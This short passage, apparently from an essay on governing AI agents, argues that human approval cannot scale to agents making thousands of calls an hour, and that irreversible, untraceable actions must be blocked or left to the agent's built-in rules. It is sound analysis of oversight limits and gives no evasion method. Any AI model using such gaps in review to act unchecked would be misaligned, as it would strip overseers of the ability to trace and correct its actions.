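Approval takes time, however, and an agent that makes thousands of calls an hour would overwhelm a reviewer. Repair, liability and training come after the harm. If nobody can undo an action and nobody can trace the agent behind it, an organization has to block the action or rely on the rules inside the agent.
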